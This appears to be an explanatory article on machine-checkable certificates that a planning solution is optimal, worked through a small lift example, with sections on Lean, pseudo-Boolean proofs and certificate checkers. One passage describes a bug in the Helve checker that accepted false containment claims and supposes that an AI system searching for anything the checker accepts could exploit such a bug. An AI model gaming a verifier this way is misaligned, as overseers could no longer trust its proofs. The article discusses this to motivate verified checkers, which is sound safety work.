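# Can people check a machine's proof that a plan is optimal?

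## What a proof of plan optimality is

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a formal description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and returns a plan. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An optimal planner also guarantees that no other plan for the same task has a lower cost. For a long time users had to take that guarantee largely on trust. Since 2023 researchers have built planners that return, along with the plan, a formal proof that no lower-cost plan exists, and a second, simpler program can check the proof. Language models now write some of these proofs. Researchers don't yet know what a person has to read before relying on such a proof, or what a person can learn from it.

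### Tasks and plans

Most work on such proofs uses STRIPS, a simple formalism from 1971. In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) define a STRIPS planning task as a finite set of true-or-false state variables, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of variables that are true in it. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen; add effects, which it makes true; delete effects, which it makes false; and a cost, which is a non-negative whole number. Applying *a* in a state *s* removes the delete effects from *s*, then puts in the add effects, and leaves all other variables unchanged.

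The goal is a set of variables that must end up true. A plan is a sequence of actions that can happen one after another from the initial state and that ends with every goal variable true. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no plan for the task costs less, so a task can have several optimal plans. The formalism also assumes that actions always have their listed effects and that the planner has complete information about the state, so "optimal" means optimal in a world that behaves exactly as described.

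People usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which separates the domain (the kinds of objects and actions) from the individual task (its objects, initial state and goal). Thousands of tasks can share one domain.

### A lift with one passenger

Miconic is a standard benchmark domain about a lift. *IPC 2023* (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023) gives its rules for that year's International Planning Competition. The lift has unlimited capacity and can move between any two floors. Passengers board only at the floor where they start and leave only at their destination.

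Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, print a complete Miconic task that is small enough to hold in one's head. The building has four floors, the lift stands at floor 1, and a single passenger waits at floor 2 for floor 3. The goal has one variable, which is true once the passenger has arrived. Every action costs 1, so a ride from floor 1 to floor 4 costs no more than a ride to floor 2. This plan solves the task:

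| Action | What must be true first | State afterwards | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to floor 2 | Lift at floor 1 | Lift at floor 2, passenger waiting | 1 |
| Board | Lift at floor 2, passenger waiting there | Lift at floor 2, passenger aboard | 2 |
| Move to floor 3 | Lift at floor 2 | Lift at floor 3, passenger aboard | 3 |
| Leave | Lift at floor 3, passenger aboard and bound for floor 3 | Lift at floor 3, passenger at destination | 4 |

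### Why checking the cost is harder than checking the plan

Anyone with the action definitions can use the table to check the plan by going down the rows, confirming that each precondition holds, and seeing that the last state satisfies the goal. The work grows mainly with the length of the plan. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans work, no cheaper plans exist, and any task it reports as unsolvable really is. The plan itself serves as proof that it works, and validation programs such as VAL routinely execute plans to check this.

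The second promise can't be checked by running through a single plan, because it concerns every possible plan. Even the lift task has infinitely many, since the lift can move between floors any number of times before it collects anyone. Only sequences that cost less than 4 could show that the plan in the table isn't optimal, and 45 sequences of one to three actions can start from the initial state. A person could check all of these by hand, but this quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer. In a four-floor building the lift always has three moves available, so for a 20-action plan there are more than a billion shorter sequences to rule out.

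Counting states instead of sequences helps, since many sequences lead to the same state, but it doesn't help enough. Each passenger is waiting, aboard or at the destination, so a building with *f* floors and *p* passengers has *f* × 3^*p* reachable states. The lift task has 12. The hardest Miconic tasks in the 2023 competition had up to 500 passengers and 200 floors, which gives a 241-digit number of states.

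The planning community faced this problem early, because its competition has had a track for optimal planners since 2004. According to Mugdan and colleagues, the organisers either computed optimal plans in advance, using domain-specific solvers and generous computing resources, or proved by hand that no plan could have a cost below some figure. Both methods work for a fixed set of benchmarks but don't help someone with a new task.

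Another option is to compare the costs of plans found by different planners. In the LeanPlan experiments, all planners that solved a given task found plans of the same cost, which is decent evidence that the costs are minimal. But three of the five configurations were versions of one planner, Scorpion, and a bug in their common code could lead all three to the same wrong cost.

Other work can depend on whether a plan is really optimal. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used an optimal planner to grade nearly a million reasoning steps as training data for models that judge reasoning. An action scored 1.0 if it belonged to some optimal plan, and at most 0.75 if it was valid but belonged to none. If the planner were wrong about which plans were optimal, those grades would be wrong too, and executing the plans would not reveal the error.

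### Lower bounds, heuristics and search

Lower bounds make it possible to prove a plan optimal without going through the endless list of rival plans. A lower bound is a number that no plan can cost less than. Zero is a lower bound for any task. For the lift task, 1 is also a lower bound, since the passenger has not arrived yet and any action costs 1. Both bounds are too low to prove that a plan for the lift task is optimal. But if someone proves a lower bound that equals the cost of a valid plan, that plan is optimal. Mugdan and colleagues use this scheme, with one check that the plan works and another that its cost is a lower bound. For the lift task, the second check requires a proof that every plan costs at least 4.

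Lower bounds often come from heuristics. A heuristic *h* estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal. It is admissible if it never overestimates that cost, so the value of an admissible heuristic at the initial state is a lower bound on the cost of any plan. A heuristic is consistent if no action lowers its value by more than the action's cost, that is, if *h*(*s*) ≤ cost(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. Consistency is easier to prove than admissibility because it concerns one action at a time. A consistent heuristic that is zero at every goal state is also admissible. Its value must fall to zero along any plan, and each action lowers it by at most that action's cost, so the starting value cannot exceed the cost of the plan.

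The number of passengers who have not yet arrived is a consistent heuristic, because one action delivers at most one passenger, and the number is zero at a goal state. In the lift task, its value at the start is 1. Five times this number is not an admissible heuristic, because its value at the start is 5 and the task has a plan of cost 4.

A\* search, introduced in 1968, records the lowest-cost path found so far to each state it has reached. It repeatedly expands (generates the successors of) the state with the smallest sum of path cost and heuristic value. If the heuristic is admissible, A\* returns an optimal plan whenever a plan exists. A heuristic that overestimates can make the search delay expanding a state on the lowest-cost path and return a higher-cost plan first. A plan validator will accept that plan because it still reaches the goal.

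This matters most for learned planners, whose decisions, heuristic or program come from machine learning, including code written by a language model. Entrants to the 2023 competition's learning track trained their systems on about 99 easy tasks per domain and were then tested on 90 tasks, many of them far larger. The main score divided a reference cost by the cost of the entrant's plan. The organisers took the reference costs from domain-specific solvers and other planners, so a good score meant that a plan was close to the best one available, which had not been proved optimal. Training can't supply that proof. Pereira and colleagues point out that admissibility has to hold in every state of every task in the domain, including tasks much bigger than the training ones, and that neither testing on examples nor learning from solved examples can establish this. Their own system, LeanPlan, has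 a language model write a heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible.

### Certificates, checkers and kernels

An optimality certificate is a machine-readable proof, for one task, that no plan has a lower cost than the one the planner returned. A checker is a small program that accepts or rejects such a proof without assuming that the program that produced it is correct. Computer scientists call a program that provides a checkable proof with each answer a certifying algorithm. In the design of Dold and colleagues, a plan validator first confirms that the plan works and adds up its cost. A separate verifier then takes the original task, that cost and the certificate, and decides whether the certificate proves the cost minimal. If the verifier rejects the certificate, the plan may well still be optimal, because the fault could be in the proof.

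The alternative is a proof assistant, a program in which people or machines write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Much recent work uses Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Lean has a kernel, a minimal program that only checks finished proofs. Lean users can also construct proofs with a good deal of automation, and bugs in that automation don't compromise the result because the kernel checks every proof it produces. A theorem in a proof assistant can also cover a whole domain, whereas a certificate covers a single task.

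### Three questions about an accepted proof

Suppose the checker has accepted. A person deciding whether to rely on the plan might still want to know any of three different things.

The plainest question is whether every step of the proof follows. If a certificate for the lift task derived the bound of 4 from the fact that the building has four floors, the plan in the table would be just as good, but the step would not follow, and a sound checker would reject it. Checkers are built to test this, and they do it far more reliably than human readers.

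A valid proof can still be of a formal statement that doesn't mean what the person had in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats these as separate questions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to define a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even though the formula doesn't state the Riemann hypothesis. In planning, the mismatch is usually less obvious. Suppose the lift task has a second passenger, waiting at floor 4 and also bound for floor 3. The lift can fetch the first passenger, then the second, and deliver both, travelling four floors in all. Or it can go to the top first, come back down to floor 2 and then go up to 3, travelling six. Each plan has three moves, two boardings and two departures, so both cost 7. Both are optimal, and a correct certificate would support either, but a building manager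 who pays for electricity would not consider them equal, because the cost counts actions and not distance. Pereira and colleagues caution that their own guarantees apply to the PDDL model, so a plan can still be suboptimal or unsafe for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

The remaining question is whether a person understands why the result is true, which they cannot learn from reading "accepted" on a screen. Someone who understands the proof for the lift task can explain why no plan gets below 4, spot an error planted in the argument, and tell what happens when the task changes. If the passenger waits at floor 1 instead, the minimum falls to 3. Adding a second passenger who makes the same trip raises it from 4 to 6, and adding a fifth floor leaves it at 4.

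Kallel and El Louadi (2026) draw a similar division for mathematics in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. They complain that the phrase "the proof has been verified" conflates separate questions. Their first two questions match the ones above. The third, whether a result is new and important, hardly arises for a lift timetable.

Some recent large proofs in mathematics have answered some of these questions but not others. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with the language model Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that, within a day, other people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two Lean organisations had certified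 that the statement was the right one. So the steps follow and the statement is sound, but people do not yet understand the proof. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and nobody had written it out for human readers. Earlier, in August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi report that four weeks later mathematicians had still not settled whether the formalisation of one of them meant what it was supposed to mean.

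People disagree about which of these questions a human reader has to take on. One view is that nobody needs to read a proof that a small kernel accepts. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, stresses that anyone can export a Lean proof and have it checked independently. Kallel and El Louadi would have experts closely read the statement and its definitions, arguing that no machine can settle whether a formal sentence matches an informal question. Others demand that people understand the proof itself. This is in the spirit of *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), which distinguishes truth as a verdict from truth as insight, and of *Truth Without Comprehension*, in which Yu (2025) worries about mathematicians rubber-stamping lists of machine proofs they can no longer follow.

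## The case for trusting a small checker

One view is that nobody should have to read optimality proofs. A planner is a large program tuned for speed, and bugs in it are easy to miss. A checker can be much smaller. If the checker is correct, any proof it accepts contains no false step, no matter who or what wrote it. A person who works through the steps again only repeats the checker's work, more slowly and less reliably. People have to get the checker right only once, and then they can use it for every plan that comes with a proof, even if nobody understands the planner.

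### Programs that justify their answers

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) worked out this view for algorithms in general in *Certifying Algorithms*. A certifying algorithm returns each output with a proof, which they call a witness, and the checker reads the witness along with the input and output.

Two of the group, Mehlhorn and Näher, came to the idea through a bug. Their software library, LEDA, included a program for deciding whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. The algorithm had been proved correct, but the proof didn't cover mistakes in the code. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug. They concluded that a program should back up every answer with something the user can easily check.

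One example is itself a proof of optimality. A matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint, and the problem is to find the largest one. The example graph has 12 nodes and a matching of five edges. Counting nodes does not rule out a sixth edge, because two nodes are left over. The witness labels four nodes 1, three nodes 2 and the rest 0, so that every edge either touches a node labeled 1 or joins two nodes labeled 2. Because edges in a matching share no endpoints, at most four of them can touch a node labeled 1 and at most one can join two nodes labeled 2, so no matching has more than five edges. LEDA's program for finding such matchings has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

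Their witness for shortest paths is closer still to planning, since an optimal plan is a cheapest path through a graph whose nodes are states. Give every state a number, starting with 0 for the initial state, so that no action raises the number by more than the action's cost. Then no path from the initial state to any state can cost less than that state's number. For the lift task, these numbers will do:

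- 0 for the initial state, and 1 for the other states in which the passenger is waiting
- 2 if the passenger is aboard at floor 2, and 3 if aboard at any other floor
- 4 if the passenger has arrived and the lift is at floor 3, and 5 if it is at any other floor

The 12 states have 38 steps between them, and none raises the number by more than 1. Every goal state has a number of at least 4, so every plan costs at least 4. A program of a few lines could check this. It could not check a building with 500 passengers the same way, because the list of states would be too long to write down.

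McConnell and colleagues insist that, besides having a simple checker, the user should easily see why a valid witness proves the output. A complete log of the program's run would fail this requirement, because the user would have to prove the whole program correct to see that the log proves the output. The user can ignore how the program found the witness and why a witness exists for every input. In the matching example, it is a hard theorem that a witness always exists, but the counting argument that shows why a witness proves the output takes only a minute to follow.

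If the checker requires a valid witness for every output, the program can be a black box or run on someone else's machine. Someone may even have tampered with it, because no valid witness exists for a wrong output. The checker needs its own copy of the input, however, because a faulty or malicious program could alter the input and then correctly solve the wrong problem.

### When the untrusted program is an AI system

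Dalrymple (2024) applies the argument to AI in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency. Dalrymple wants black-box AI systems to do the hard work of searching for proofs, and a formally verified checker to decide which proofs to accept. Dalrymple argues that testing can't replace this because a model that passes a finite set of tests may still fail on the next input.

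In the proposed "gatekeeper" design, AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. Another AI system looks for a proof that a controller will meet the specification, for example that the chance of harm stays below a stated figure. People review the model and the specification, while the checker verifies the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the controller can go into service.

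In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the thesis, Ammann explains that the programme has since moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools because AI progressed faster than expected. It has also stopped counting on a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. AI still does the searching, and the checker stays small and trusted. Ammann adds that people must then audit the specifications and assumptions carefully, because the checker cannot catch errors in them.

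Certificates overlap with proofs that people could already write. A constructive proof also supplies a witness, because it builds the object whose existence it asserts, and Lean can check a theorem about one lift timetable just as it can check a theorem about all of them. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying if it has to work on every input and has a formal correctness proof. The program then outputs its own text, that proof and a record of its run. They admit that this is impractical, because people turn to certificates when they can't prove the whole program correct.

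The difference is mostly one of convenience. Convenience matters a good deal for planners, which few people would want to verify line by line, and for AI-written software, where a certificate can serve as an auditing tool. Nothing in particular pushes a model to write readable code, and forcing it to would be hard. It seems easier to require a separate certificate that people and programs can inspect, and the code can then stay unreadable.

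### From unsolvable tasks to optimal plans

Planning researchers first built certificates for tasks that have no plan. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) explains two such systems, which Eriksson, Röger and Helmert published in 2017 and 2018. An alternative to certificates is a planner with its own formal correctness proof, but such a planner takes a long time to write and runs more slowly, and its developers have to revise the proof whenever they change the program.

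The 2017 system uses inductive sets, which are sets of states that no action leads out of. If an inductive set contains the initial state and no goal state, the task has no plan. Suppose the lift doors jam on floor 2, so the passenger can't board. The states in which the passenger is waiting form an inductive set, because the only possible action is moving the lift. The set contains the initial state and no goal state, so the passenger will never arrive.

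This also avoids the need to list states. The set has four members in a four-floor building and 200 in a 200-floor building, but the description "the passenger is waiting" stays the same. Real certificates describe sets with logical formulas or binary decision diagrams. These diagrams are compact flowcharts that test one variable at a time and end in "in the set" or "not in the set". The checker works on the descriptions and never has to go through the members.

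The 2018 system is a set of proof rules about dead states, which are states that no plan passes through. A proof shows that more and more sets of states are dead. Once these include the initial state or all the goal states, the task has no plan. The rules made it easier to combine heuristics, because different heuristics can require different kinds of set description and an inductive certificate could not always combine them.

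Mugdan and colleagues extended this work to optimal plans in 2023. They want a certificate system to have five properties:

- **Soundness:** only true lower bounds have certificates.
- **Completeness:** every true lower bound has one.
- **Efficient generation:** producing the certificate adds at most a polynomial overhead to the planner's running time, so the extra work doesn't grow exponentially.
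- **Efficient verification:** the checking time is polynomial in the size of the certificate.
- **Generality:** developers can adapt many common planning techniques to produce certificates.

Someone who relies on an accepted certificate needs only the first of these. If one of the others is missing, the user gets no certificate, or one that takes too long to check, but knows that this has happened.

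### Capping the cost

Their first method turns optimality into a question of solvability. To prove that every plan costs at least *x*, they rewrite the task so that a plan can cost at most *x* − 1, and then prove that the rewritten task has no plan.

The rewritten task has extra variables *c*₀, *c*₁, …, *c*ₓ₋₁, which record the plan's cost so far. At the start, *c*₀ is true. Each action *a* has one copy for each possible cost so far, *i*, for which *i* + cost(*a*) is less than *x*. Copy *i* requires *c*ᵢ to be true and replaces it with the variable for *i* + cost(*a*). Mugdan and colleagues prove that the rewritten task is unsolvable exactly when the original task has no plan with cost below *x*.

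In the lift task *x* is 4. The plan's first three actions still work and bring the passenger to floor 3 at a total cost of 3. The passenger then can't leave the lift, because leaving would bring the total to 4 and the rewritten task has no copy of that action that reaches 4.

The method works for any task whose optimal cost is already known, and it can reuse the existing unsolvability certificates. But the checker receives only the rewritten task, so it can't detect a mistake in the rewriting. Producing the certificate can also take far more work than finding the plan.

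Mugdan and colleagues show this with *n* lights and *n* switches. All the lights are off at first, each action turns one on, and the goal is to have them all on. A\* search with the LM-cut heuristic finds an optimal plan after expanding only *n* states, because LM-cut gives the exact remaining cost for this task. Within a budget of *n* − 1, 2^*n* − 1 states are reachable, which is every combination of lights except all on.

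LM-cut is now almost useless because it ignores delete effects. In its simplified version of the task, an action adds a new cost variable but never removes the old one, so the copies of actions that start from the old cost stay available and the budget never runs out. LM-cut detects a dead end only when *n* − 1 lights are on and no action is left. There are *n* such states, and the search has to expand the other 2^*n* − 1 − *n*. For 20 lights, the planner needs 20 expansions to find the plan and 1,048,555 to prove that no cheaper plan exists.

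### Building up a lower bound

The second method keeps the original task and uses rules that deal with costs directly. A set of states has a lower bound of *b* if reaching the goal from any state in the set costs at least *b*. Some of the rules are obvious. Every set has a lower bound of 0, a set's lower bound also applies to its subsets, and the smaller of two sets' lower bounds applies to their union.

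The progression rule does most of the work. In the example that Mugdan and colleagues give, a state that is not a goal state has two successors. The first costs 6 to reach and has a lower bound of 2. The second costs 4 to reach and has a lower bound of 5. Any plan has to go through one of them, so the state itself has a lower bound of

min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = min(8, 9) = 8.

The same reasoning applies to a whole set *S* that contains no goal state. Suppose that every action of cost *i* leads from *S* either back into *S* or into a set with lower bound *b*ᵢ. Any plan that starts in *S* must leave it to reach a goal. If it leaves by an action of cost *i*, that action and the rest of the plan cost at least *i* + *b*ᵢ in total. Any actions before that can't lower the plan's cost, because no action has a negative cost. So the smallest value of *i* + *b*ᵢ is a lower bound for *S*.

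Four uses of this rule prove the lower bound for the lift task, where every action costs 1:

| Set of states | Where one action can lead | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger has not arrived | Any state | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Passenger has not arrived and is not aboard at floor 3 | Passenger has not arrived | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Passenger is waiting | Passenger is still waiting, or is aboard at floor 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
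| Passenger is waiting and the lift is not at floor 2 | Passenger is waiting | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The initial state belongs to the last set, so every plan costs at least 4. The table would be the same for a building with 200 floors. The light-switch proof is no harder. If at least *i* lights are off, the remaining cost is at least *i*, and applying the rule *n* times proves this for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

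Someone who understands the task can choose such sets, but a planner has to build them from its own search. Mugdan and colleagues show how to do this for blind search, which uses no heuristic and expands states in order of their cost from the start. If the optimal cost is *c*, the planner puts each state it reached at cost *g* into the sets for all lower bounds up to *c* − *g*.

A\* skips some states because their heuristic values are high, so the certificate also needs a proof of each value that the search relied on. Mugdan and colleagues show how to produce these proofs for *h*-max, a heuristic that ignores delete effects and returns the estimated cost of the most expensive goal variable. For the lift task, *h*-max gives 3 at the start. This estimate leaves out the fourth action because, without delete effects, the lift can be at floor 2 and floor 3 at once.

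This system is also sound and complete. Its efficiency and generality depend on the planning algorithm, so developers have to work out each new heuristic separately.

### What the certificates cost

Mugdan and colleagues added both methods to Fast Downward, a widely used planner, and ran it on 1,190 tasks in which every action costs 1 and 637 tasks with other costs. Each planner run had 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory, and the checker had four hours for each certificate. They implemented the cost cap only for the first group of tasks. This table combines the two groups where both apply:

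| Method | Solved without a certificate | Certificate produced | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound rules, blind search | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| Lower-bound rules, *h*-max | 793 | 652 | 558 |
| Cost cap, *h*-max | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| Cost cap, merge-and-shrink | 549 | 339 | 316 |

Merge-and-shrink, a heuristic that solves a simplified version of the task, performs better under the capped budget than *h*-max does. For the cost cap, the first column gives the number of tasks for which A\* with LM-cut found the plan.

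With the lower-bound rules, blind search produced certificates for just over 88% of the tasks it could solve, and *h*-max for 82%. The checker finished checking 98% of the blind-search certificates and 86% of the *h*-max ones. Planning took about ten times as long on average when the planner also wrote a certificate. With the cost cap and *h*-max, planning was often at least a hundred times slower.

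A tenfold slowdown is tolerable for a plan that matters. The first two rows show a more worrying result. *h*-max solved 93 more tasks than blind search but had 49 fewer verified answers, because its certificates contain a separate proof for every state the search used the heuristic to skip. A better heuristic makes planning easier, but much of that gain can be lost in checking if each heuristic value needs its own proof.

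The checker accepted every proof it finished checking, and all the losses in the last column came from the time and memory limits. This is good evidence that Fast Downward's answers were right on those tasks. It is weaker evidence that the checker works, since a checker that accepted everything would have produced the same result.

### When the checker is wrong

The checker in these experiments was a C++ program called Helve, and Nicodemus later found a serious bug in it. One of Helve's rules covers claims that one set of actions is contained in another. Because of a wrong variable name, the program compared the second set with itself, so it accepted every such claim. In theory, someone could exploit this to "prove" that almost any task has no plan. Helve would reject the simplest version of the false proof, but Nicodemus says a forger could adapt it to particular tasks.

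The 2023 results are probably unaffected, because Mugdan and colleagues needed only two of Helve's other basic rules. But their certificates came from a planner whose developers had designed it to write valid ones. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept could well find a bug like this. Dalrymple's programme is intended for such systems, which is why Dalrymple asks for a checker that is itself formally verified.

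Nicodemus has begun to write a certificate checker in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only certificates for tasks that are unsolvable. As of January 2026, it could not yet handle the descriptions of state sets, so it could not check real certificates. The pseudo-Boolean certificates of Dold and colleagues have an advantage because a formally verified checker already exists for the main part of those proofs.

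Even a verified checker would miss errors in translation. Fast Downward translates the PDDL task into STRIPS, and Helve checks the certificate against that translation. If the translation is wrong, both the planner and the checker will work on the wrong task. McConnell and colleagues warned that the checker should work from the original input, so Nicodemus also wants a verified translator.

These problems are specific to particular programs and people can fix them, so they don't weaken the general argument much. A person who distrusts Helve would do better to write a second checker than to read a certificate by hand, and the second checker could also check the next thousand certificates.

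### Two certificates for one bound

Even a perfect checker may not give readers everything they want. The table for the lift task proves that every plan costs at least 4, and blind search produces another proof of the same bound. In the second proof, the set for lower bound 4 contains only the initial state. The set for 3 contains the four states that the search reached at a cost of at most 1, the set for 2 contains five states, and the set for 1 contains eight. None of these is a goal state, and every action leads where the progression rule requires.

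A sound checker accepts both proofs, and both establish the same bound. The table follows the passenger's journey: the lift has to get to floor 2, pick the passenger up, get to floor 3 and let the passenger out. The blind-search certificate records that the planner examined every state it could reach at a cost below 4 and found no goal. Defenders of the small checker can concede that users learn from its acceptance that the bound holds, but not why. They would add that someone who only wants to run the lift doesn't need the reason. Someone who wants to know what happens when the passenger waits at floor 1 can work it out from the table, but would have to run the planner again if they had only the blind-search certificate.

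## How a search run becomes a checkable proof

The lower-bound rules of Mugdan and colleagues work on whole sets of states, so a checker for them needs built-in rules about actions, costs and set descriptions. In 2025, Dold and colleagues expressed optimality proofs in more basic terms, writing the planning task, the record of the search and the lower bound as inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. VeriPB, a general-purpose checker with no planning-specific rules, can then check most of the proof. People already used VeriPB in other fields, such as constraint programming and MaxSAT, where a solver tries to satisfy as many conditions as possible.

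### Inequalities over zeros and ones

A pseudo-Boolean constraint is an inequality of the form

*a*₁ℓ₁ + *a*₂ℓ₂ + … + *a*ₙℓₙ ≥ *A*.

The coefficients and *A* are non-negative whole numbers. Each ℓ is a literal, meaning either a variable *x*, which is 0 or 1, or its negation ¬*x*, which equals 1 − *x*. For example, ¬aboard + ¬waiting ≥ 1 means the passenger can't be both aboard and waiting.

The coefficients make it easy to reason about costs. If the binary digits *c*₂, *c*₁ and *c*₀ hold the cost so far, then 4*c*₂ + 2*c*₁ + *c*₀ ≥ 3 is true exactly when that cost is at least 3. Proving a bound of a million takes 21 variables with binary digits, but a million with the cost cap of Mugdan and colleagues, which needs one variable for every possible cost.

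Cutting planes, a proof system from 1987, derives new constraints from old ones. It has one axiom and three rules:

- For any literal ℓ, a proof may state that ℓ ≥ 0.
- Linear combination multiplies two constraints by non-negative whole numbers and adds them.
- Division divides a constraint by a positive whole number and rounds every number in it up.
- Saturation lowers any coefficient greater than *A* to *A*.

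Suppose *x* + *y* ≥ 1, *y* + *z* ≥ 1 and *x* + *z* ≥ 1. Adding all three gives 2*x* + 2*y* + 2*z* ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2, so at least two of the variables are 1.

Spelling out every such step would make proofs very long, so VeriPB also accepts a shortcut called reverse unit propagation (RUP). To confirm a constraint, the checker assumes it is false and looks for variables that can now have only one value. It fills those in and repeats the search until nothing changes or two values clash. A clash proves the constraint. The checker never tries out values for the remaining variables, which keeps it fast but means it can't confirm some true constraints. In the example above, assuming that at most one of *x*, *y* and *z* is 1 doesn't settle the value of any of them, so the proof has to include the addition and the division.

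The last ingredient is reification, which names a constraint with a new variable. The variable *r* is 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it doesn't. For *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2, two ordinary constraints achieve this:

2¬*r* + *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2 and 2*r* + ¬*x* + ¬*y* + ¬*z* ≥ 2.

If *r* is 1, the left constraint becomes the original constraint. If *r* is 0, the right constraint requires at least two of the three variables to be 0, so the original constraint is false. Later constraints can use *r* like any other variable, so a proof can build complicated conditions in layers.

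A VeriPB file is unpleasant to read. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) gives the example "pol 5 6 +", which adds constraints 5 and 6. A line beginning with "rup" states a constraint for the checker to confirm by propagation. VeriPB can also expand a proof into more explicit steps with hints, which CakePB, a formally verified program, can then check.

### An invariant over states and costs

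Dold and colleagues certify that no plan costs less than some bound *B*. Their certificate is about pairs (*s*, *c*), where *s* is a state and *c* is the cost of getting there. It defines a property φ of such pairs and proves three lemmas about it:

- **Initial state lemma:** φ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** if φ holds for (*s*, *c*) and an action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, then φ holds for (*s*′, *c* + cost(*a*)), as long as the new cost is below *B*.
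- **Goal lemma:** if φ holds for (*s*, *c*) and *s* is a goal state, then *c* is at least *B*.

An invariant is a property that every action preserves. The invariant here resembles the inductive sets in the older unsolvability certificates, but also includes a running cost.

The proof that such a certificate is sound is short. Suppose some plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ costs less than *B*. Let *s*ᵢ be the state after the first *i* actions and *g*ᵢ their total cost. No action has a negative cost, so every *g*ᵢ is below *B*. The initial state lemma shows that φ holds for (*s*₀, 0), and applying the inductivity lemma *n* times shows that φ holds for (*s*ₙ, *g*ₙ). But *s*ₙ is a goal state, so the goal lemma gives *g*ₙ ≥ *B*, which contradicts the assumption. So if a validator has confirmed a plan of cost *B*, that plan is optimal.

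A suitable φ exists whenever the bound is true, because the property "some sequence of actions reaches *s* at cost *c*" satisfies all three lemmas. Writing this property down may take an enormous amount of space.

The certificate represents φ as a sequence of reifications. Each one may use the state variables, the cost digits and the variables defined earlier in the sequence, and the last variable is 1 when φ holds. The inductivity lemma also needs a second copy of every variable to describe the situation after an action. For the move from floor 1 to floor 2, the encoding requires that the lift is at floor 1 before and at floor 2 afterwards, that the passenger's status stays the same, that the cost rises by 1, and that the new cost is below *B*. The verifier confirms that the encoding matches the task, itself makes the second copy of φ, and checks the three proofs. This takes polynomial time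 in the size of the task and the certificate.

### The lift task, state by state

For the lift task, *B* is 4. Blind search finds eight non-goal states, with minimum costs from 0 to 3, and first reaches the goal at cost 4. The invariant holds for a pair (*s*, *c*) if *s* is in the table below and *c* is at least the cost recorded there for *s*, or if *c* is at least 4.

| State | Recorded cost | Possible actions | Recorded cost of the next state |
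|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, lift at floor 1 | 0 | 3 moves | 1 |
| Waiting, lift at floor 2 | 1 | 3 moves, board | 0 or 1; 2 after boarding |
| Waiting, lift at floor 3 | 1 | 3 moves | 0 or 1 |
| Waiting, lift at floor 4 | 1 | 3 moves | 0 or 1 |
| Aboard, lift at floor 2 | 2 | 3 moves | 3 |
| Aboard, lift at floor 1 | 3 | 3 moves | 2 or 3 |
| Aboard, lift at floor 3 | 3 | 3 moves, leave | 2 or 3; 4 after leaving |
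| Aboard, lift at floor 4 | 3 | 3 moves | 2 or 3 |

The initial state is in the top row at cost 0, as the initial state lemma requires. The goal lemma holds because the table contains no goal states, so a goal state can satisfy φ only at a cost of 4 or more. The inductivity lemma covers the 26 transitions out of these states. Every action costs 1, so the number in the last column must not exceed the recorded cost by more than 1, and it never does. The ten transitions out of the bottom three states need no checking, because the cost after any of them is at least 4.

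Besides the bound, the table shows that the original plan is the only one that costs 4. The recorded cost rises by exactly 1 in eight of the 26 transitions, and the only chain of these transitions from the start to the goal is the original plan.

The checks catch some wrong entries in the table, but not all. If the table gave 4 for "aboard, lift at floor 3", the move there from floor 2 would break the invariant, because it arrives at cost 3. If the table gave 2 for the same state, leaving the lift would lead to a goal state at cost 3. But if it gave 2 for "aboard, lift at floor 4", every check would still succeed, even though the cheapest way to reach that state costs 3. A valid certificate guarantees only that no state is cheaper to reach than its entry, so an entry may be lower than the true cost.

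Like any record of blind search, the table doesn't contain the reason for the bound. It gives floor 4 as much space as floor 2, although the best plan never goes to floor 4. Adding a fifth floor would increase the table to ten states and 42 transitions. With 200 floors, it would have 400 states and 79,602 transitions, but the bound would still be 4.

The list is long because of the search. The certificate format would also allow an invariant based on the earlier table of lower bounds, which works for any number of floors:

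- If the passenger is waiting and the lift is not at floor 2, the cost is at least 0.
- If the passenger is waiting and the lift is at floor 2, it is at least 1.
- If the passenger is aboard and the lift is not at floor 3, it is at least 2.
- If the passenger is aboard and the lift is at floor 3, it is at least 3.
- If the passenger has arrived, it is at least 4.

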